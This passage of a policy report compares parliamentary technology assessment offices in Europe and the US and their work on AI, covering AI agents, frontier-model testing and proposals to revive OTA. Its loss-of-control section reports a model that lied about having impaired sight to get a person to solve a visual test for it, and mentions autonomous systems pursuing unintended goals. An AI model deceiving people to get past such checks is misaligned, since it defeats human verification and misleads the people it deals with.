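The project ran from September 2024 to April 2026, according to the database entry in EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. The text covers studies and debates up to May 2026. The Bundestag paper is dated 10 June, and on 8 July the committee approved the report and discussed it with experts in public. The process took 22 months from start to hearing, nearly the same as OTA's surveillance study in the 1980s. The research took about 20 of those months, and the parliamentary steps that followed took only two or three.

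The delay weakened the answer to the question members cared about most. The models in the laboratory trial were about a year old by the time of the hearing, and companies had since released stronger ones. When TAB wrote that something was "currently" unlikely, the best evidence for this described the situation in mid-2025. A member who read only the headline finding could easily have missed that.

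TAB could not have avoided most of this gap by writing faster. A laboratory trial needs participants, weeks of practical work and analysis, and a summary of it can only be as current as the models the participants used. A report finished in early 2025 would have been worse because the trial did not yet exist.

The delay mattered much less for the policy options. Screening DNA orders, strengthening the convention and detecting outbreaks early make sense whichever model is newest. The legislation was also still open. The Biotech Act was only a proposal, and a US Senate bill on DNA screening dated from January 2026, so Robert Walker's complaint that OTA's reports came after the decisions does not apply here. Only the option of restricting access to particular models depends closely on what those models can do, and for that option TAB proposed repeated reassessment.

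### Who noticed AI agents first

ÖAW-ITA sends the Austrian parliament short notes on emerging subjects twice a year. One six-page note, *KI-Agenten* (ÖAW-ITA, May 2025), covered AI agents, including a standard for communication between agents that Google had presented only the month before. It also explained "large action models", which developers train on sequences of actions, such as clicking through a program, rather than mainly on text.

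ÖAW-ITA raised four problems with AI agents. Agents inherit the unreliability of language models, and because agents act, their mistakes do more damage. They need access to private data such as calendars, emails and payment details. Users cannot be sure that an agent will book the cheapest flight rather than one from its provider's business partner. It is also unclear who pays when an agent makes a payment that nobody intended. The note also called logical reasoning a weakness of generative AI, citing a poor result on a mathematics olympiad, but that assessment is now outdated. The institute recommended continuous monitoring, beginning with a short study.

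TAB's horizon scanning also produced a short profile of large action models, but the Bundestag approved a full study of agents only in June 2026, 13 months after the Austrian note. EPTA (2024) lists the study among new projects as "The potential and risks of using AI agents". The Bundestag's selection round, which did not open until spring 2026, is a likelier reason for the gap than lack of knowledge. The Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB was a partner in the Austrian note, so its researchers knew the subject in May 2025.

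Austria's advantage is small, however, because it rests on a short note rather than a full study. ÖAW-ITA wrote a short assessment of generative AI and politics in May 2023, but parliament did not commission the full study until spring 2024, with delivery due that October. The network as a whole published nothing jointly on agents. It turned to energy in 2025 and urban mobility in 2026, so its latest joint report on AI dates from October 2024.

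### Loss of control and the testing of frontier models

Besides misuse and mistakes, some researchers and AI companies fear that developers could lose control of general-purpose systems that surpass human abilities. They want independent experts to test the most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous behaviour. None of the publications described above is mainly about loss of control or such testing.

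The Rathenau Instituut came closest to addressing loss of control in 2023. It explained that highly autonomous systems might pursue goals that their developers and users never intended, and reported that some experts saw a threat to humanity's existence while others considered this speculative and a distraction from present harms. It also described a model that got a person to solve a visual test for it by falsely claiming to have impaired sight. But the institute took no position on the dispute, and none of its five courses of action is specifically about loss of control, although the power to withdraw a harmful application might help.

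EPTA's 2023 summary treated the belief that machines were acquiring human-like intelligence as a misperception to correct. Its 2024 summary was more open and said it was uncertain how advanced AI systems would become. The 2024 summary listed the British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes among its policy examples. It described the tests run by the British institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), but did not discuss whether parliaments should require such tests or see the results. The Austrian note on agents is about software that pursues goals without close supervision, but it does not mention loss of control.

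Report 217 uses results from tests on advanced models and mentions that companies test their own, but its subject is people who misuse AI rather than AI that acts against its operators' wishes. This omission may be partly explained by how the offices work, since they mostly study what members or ministries request and prefer questions on which there is evidence. TAB's study of agents would be an obvious place to start addressing it.

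### Using AI to write the assessments

The offices have also begun to use generative AI. In its 2023 report, EPTA asked ChatGPT to define technology assessment, printed part of the answer and found it "difficult to criticise". TAB labels the illustration on its web page about report 217 as AI-generated, and it has had guidelines on generative AI since November 2025.

Some evidence suggests that AI saves parliaments time on routine work. According to EPTA, a French language model summarises amendments to bills and assigns them to the right committee and ministry in 15 minutes, a job that used to take one person six to ten hours. An assessment office has similar tasks, such as searching literature, comparing laws and translating summaries. Research took up most of the time spent on report 217, so a faster first reading of the literature could save a noticeable amount of time. It would not speed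 up the outside experts' work, the laboratory trials or the committee's schedule.

The main risk is to the offices' credibility. EPTA warned in 2023 that language models are designed to produce plausible text rather than true text, and an invented source in a report on a disputed subject would give opponents a reason to dismiss the whole report. Checking each reference by hand prevents this but uses up some of the time saved. Independence is also a concern, because an office that relies on a company's model to summarise evidence about that company's products has to show that the model did not bias the summary. In 2024 the Dutch government required its own departments to complete data protection and algorithm impact assessments before any use of generative AI, and in principle did not permit them to use ChatGPT.

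## Proposals to copy or revive the model for AI, 2019 to 2026

The Bundestag has an office to study AI agents, though it may be slow to do so. The US Congress has had no separate office of this kind since it closed OTA. Since 2019, members and outside groups have proposed reviving OTA, strengthening the technology team inside GAO, appointing a science adviser for Congress, and opening an office to train staff in using AI.

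Proposals that name TAB, the Rathenau Institute or EPTA as their model for AI foresight are hard to find. The American ones are modeled on OTA or other offices in Congress. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published by the news site Transformer in June 2026, credited Germany's early study of ChatGPT to the country having kept its equivalent of OTA, but the remedies it discussed for Congress were American.

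### Bringing back OTA

In September 2019 Representatives Mark Takano and Bill Foster and Senators Thom Tillis and Mazie Hirono introduced a bill to reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Tillis was the only Republican of the four. According to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*, a draft let any member of Congress request an assessment, whereas the 1972 Act had mainly reserved this for committee chairs. A board split evenly between the parties would approve requests and try to serve both equally. The office would release preliminary findings before its final reports and help members with the technical side of their bills.

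The House included $6 million for OTA in its fiscal year 2020 spending bill, but the Senate removed it. Takano's separate bill to revive the office never left committee. He and his allies introduced it twice more, the second time explicitly citing generative AI as a reason. MeriTalk reported that Takano called it the "type of exploding technology" that needed an OTA. Support in the House still fell. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article that favours the revival, counts 51 cosponsors for the first House bill, including one Republican, then 31 for the second and 11 for the third, all Democrats. GAO's growing technology team may have made a new office seem less urgent.

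On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked the appropriations subcommittee for $6 million to restart OTA in fiscal year 2026. Congress had given the office no money by the end of 2025. Takano's office said it would reintroduce the bill before the congressional term ended in January 2027, but gave no date. Tillis's staff said he did not intend to sponsor it.

Six million dollars, also the amount Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025, could pay for an office on the scale of Germany's TAB, which has an annual budget of about €2.6 million. It would not rebuild the old OTA, whose last full budget of $22 million equals about $45 million today. Zach Graves, who has argued for a new office since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

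Congress would still have to decide how a new office should share the work with GAO. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a paper for Harvard University's Ash Center, Graves and Schuman (2020) compared enlarging GAO's team, reviving OTA with new rules, and doing both. They preferred doing both, which they considered riskier but potentially more rewarding. GAO would study federal programmes and spending, where it has expertise and authority. A small Technology Assessment Service would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies. Under this division, most questions about AI agents would go to the new service, since private companies build and sell the agents.

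Graves and Schuman wanted the service's director to decide which reports to publish and to have some time for studies looking 10 or 20 years ahead. They suggested that a request signed by about a tenth of a chamber's members could count as much as one from a committee's leaders. They also recommended adopting practices from offices abroad, such as the European practice of consulting ordinary citizens and the British practice of checking how often debates and committee reports cite the office's work. They did not mention TAB, the Rathenau Institute or EPTA.

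### The team inside the audit office

GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) started in January 2019 with 49 staff and now has more than 100. It also audits federal science programmes, and in its first year less than half of its resources went to technology assessment. GAO published close to 40 assessments between 2019 and September 2025. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that GAO could meet "almost any congressional S&T [science and technology] need".

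Much of STAA's work on AI is short. Its two-page Spotlights take three months, according to GAO (2025). One on AI agents came out in September 2025, four months after the Austrian note on the subject and nine months before the Bundestag approved its study. The team also advises members and their staff directly. In written testimony to Senate appropriators, Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO, reported over 90 technical consultations in a year. In May 2026 GAO published a framework for comparing American AI capabilities with those of other countries, based on a literature search, a survey, and interviews and meetings with experts. The framework is mainly for analysts who will make such comparisons later.

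GAO's STAA team began a horizon-scanning series with *On the Horizon* (2024), which EPTA includes in its database of members' reports. The team is EPTA's American associate member, so it can already compare methods with TAB and the Rathenau Institute.

Critics doubt that an audit office can do technology assessment well. Graves and Schuman quote an outside evaluation of GAO's first attempt, in 2002, which praised the report but found GAO's audit culture "quite different from the culture required". They argue that auditors check facts against rules, whereas a study of gene editing or social media must also address ethics and effects on democracy. STAA answered some of this criticism in December 2019 by adding policy options, which GAO's earlier assessments lacked, to its methods handbook.

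STAA has no statute of its own, so Congress has not guaranteed its existence. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, released a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*. The bill would require GAO to keep STAA running and to give it "complete research independence", a phrase from the law on the Congressional Research Service. Any committee or member could request studies, data or briefings, including classified ones, and the director could also start work without a request. Horizon scanning would become a legal duty. GAO could hire AI specialists outside the normal civil service rules and take on fellows for up to two years.

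The draft's funding provisions are more modest. It would authorise $13.4 million a year for ten years, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. In 2019 GAO expected 70 STAA staff to cost $15 million a year. At that rate, $13.4 million would pay for about 60 people, far fewer than STAA has now. The draft leaves open whether the sum would replace GAO's existing spending on the team or add to it. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was still looking for sponsors for the draft in both chambers.

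Because STAA is part of GAO, cuts to GAO can also affect it. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and Dodaro warned that GAO would then have to curtail its investment in science and technology. Roll Call reported that the attempt failed, but GAO is still shrinking. Its budget request for 2027 would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024, although it lists emerging technology among its five priorities. STAA would be harder to close as a symbolic gesture than OTA was, because few voters or members of Congress know it exists, but it could lose much of its staff in a dispute unrelated to technology. The president appoints the head of GAO, who chooses STAA's director, whereas OTA's director answered only to members of Congress.

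### An adviser and a training office

A second draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an adviser in 2019, in a study Congress had requested. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser for five years from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from STAA. The deputy would come from whichever of the two did not supply the adviser.

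This office would mainly direct members to existing experts. It would also answer questions itself, help committees recruit technical staff and keep a database of science fellows. Executive agencies would have to give it information on request unless a law forbade it. Technology industry leaders would contribute to its monthly briefings, which is a weakness in a body meant to be independent, since companies already brief Congress on AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was seeking sponsors for this draft too, and the text does not authorise a specific sum.

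In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, asked House appropriators in March for $1 million to set up a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH). Its six employees would teach House members and staff to use approved AI tools. The proposal is modeled on the House's whistleblower office, which Congress also created to fill a specific gap. C-TECH would not assess technology, so it could not replace OTA or STAA, but staff who use AI every day would probably read assessments of AI more critically.

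### Proposals outside the United States

In Europe, recent proposals on parliaments and AI also pay little attention to the existing offices. In June, Bergamini put a draft resolution to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution encourages national parliaments to set up permanent committees on AI and calls on governments to fund foresight into the technology's effects. It names no technology assessment office, even though the Council of Europe is an associate member of EPTA. A committee would give AI regular attention, but its members would still need someone to do the research.

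In *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020), Fitsilis, who works in the Greek parliament's scientific service, wanted members of parliament and governments to work together on the law for these algorithms. Parliamentary research services and specialised agencies would supply detailed analysis and strategic advice. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers, according to Transformer.

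### The case against copying

The most obvious objection is still that studies take too long, since AI companies can release several generations of models during a single study. Supporters reply that offices can publish shorter papers, as TAB did on ChatGPT and STAA does with its Spotlights. Graves and Schuman warn that an office that relies too much on short papers will duplicate the Congressional Research Service and lose authority. They suggest choosing a few lasting topics, such as AI, and regularly updating the main report on each. This is the better answer for AI because an office can keep the analysis of law and ownership and replace only the evidence on what models can do.

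Requiring consensus could also make an office timid. Graves and Schuman feared that members of a revived OTA Board would delay or censor reports on disputed subjects, so they considered limiting the Board to an advisory role. They admitted that this had a drawback, since OTA's strongest Republican defenders had sat on its Board. In the Bundestag, consensus restricts the choice of topics rather than TAB's findings.

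The Policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree and why, so that an apparent consensus does not hide their differences. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in 2024 with 29 European specialists on AI policy (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The specialists largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical detail in keeping AI law up to date. They also considered the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens more say, to be among the less likely. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the results are weak evidence of companies' views. An assessment office could use the same method on a question like loss of control of AI, where a forced consensus would be of little use to members.

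The objection that a small office cannot test the most advanced models itself is largely right. Testing requires specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than a legislature can, and access to models before their release. Neither draft act would require companies to grant that access. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied in Transformer that Congress doesn't need people at the cutting edge of AI, only people who know much more than the average legislator. That level of expertise is enough to interpret other people's tests, as TAB did in its report on AI and biological weapons, but not to find out what an unreleased model can do.

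Governments have created AI security institutes for that purpose. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could hire experts. There is still a case for a parliamentary office, because the institute belongs to the executive, and Congress founded OTA because members did not want to rely on the executive's experts. Britain has both an institute and a parliamentary office in EPTA. An institute also concentrates on security, while a legislature has to deal with work, schools and liability as well. The two would complement each other best if the parliamentary office had a right to see the institute's results. The Tech CONNECT draft's rule on information from executive agencies comes close to this.

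The last difficulty, which Kosar pointed out, is that Congress writes laws itself, whereas in a parliamentary system civil servants develop much of the policy. A copy of TAB would therefore give American members less than they need, since TAB sets out options and leaves the drafting to others. This is a reason to add services to the European model, such as the help with bills that Takano proposed, but not a strong reason to go without an office, because OTA served Congress for two decades and the Europeans adapted its design to their own systems.

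Changes in Congress since 1995 are a bigger obstacle. Graves and Schuman report that House committees lost a third of their staff between 1994 and 1996, while the staff of House leaders more than doubled by 2016. OTA worked mainly for committees, so fewer people could have time to read a new office's reports, even if the reports were excellent. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) also traces the problem partly to Congress's weakened ability to absorb expert advice.

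### One question, three offices

Suppose a legislature that has no office today had already set one up using one of three designs, and a committee asked in early December 2026 what AI agents would mean for the law. The dates below assume that each office works as fast as its real counterpart.

| Design | First answer | Longer study | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract office like TAB | Background paper in mid-February 2027 | October 2029 at the earliest | Parliamentary groups and committees, subject to consensus |
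| Public institute like the Rathenau Institute | Short message within weeks | Around the end of 2027 | Committees, and also ministries |
| Unit in an audit office like STAA | Two-page explainer in March 2027 | About June 2028 | In practice, party and committee leaders |

The contract office has the widest range. It could deliver a background paper in ten weeks, as TAB did on ChatGPT, but only if the committee commissioned it outside the normal selection round and the office already knew the subject. Otherwise the committee would wait for the next round, which would normally end 18 months after the June 2026 round. A study that took as long as TAB's on AI and biotechnology would then take another 22 months. The Bundestag is better placed because agents are already in its current programme. If the project starts now and also takes 22 months, members could discuss the result in autumn 2028.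 They would get commissioned expert reports and policy options on a question that every parliamentary group had agreed to ask.

The public institute could send a message before the next debate if it had already researched agents. The nearest precedent for the longer study is the Rathenau Institute's overview of generative AI, which appeared 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Like that overview, the study would probably urge particular courses of action. The institute could also ask the public which tasks they are willing to hand over to an agent, which TAB and STAA are less well equipped to find out. The committee would have to accept that ministries compete for the same researchers.

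STAA would have an advantage in practice, because it could hand over its 2025 Spotlight the same day and send an expert to brief the committee while it prepared a new Spotlight. The date for its longer study is the least certain of the three, since it assumes OTA's average of 18 months. That study would probably be strongest on how government departments buy and use agents, because GAO is used to examining departments. It might be weaker on whether people should let an agent spend their money or speak for them. A backbencher who wanted the study would also need a committee leader to request it, because GAO can rarely take on requests from individual members.

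None of the three could require a company to show it an agent before release. If the committee had to vote in spring 2027 on who pays when an agent makes a purchase by mistake, it would have only a short paper under any of the designs. For a vote in early 2028, only the public institute would likely have finished its longer study. The contract office's full report would arrive in time for a revision of the law, but its evidence on what agents can do would need updating until publication.
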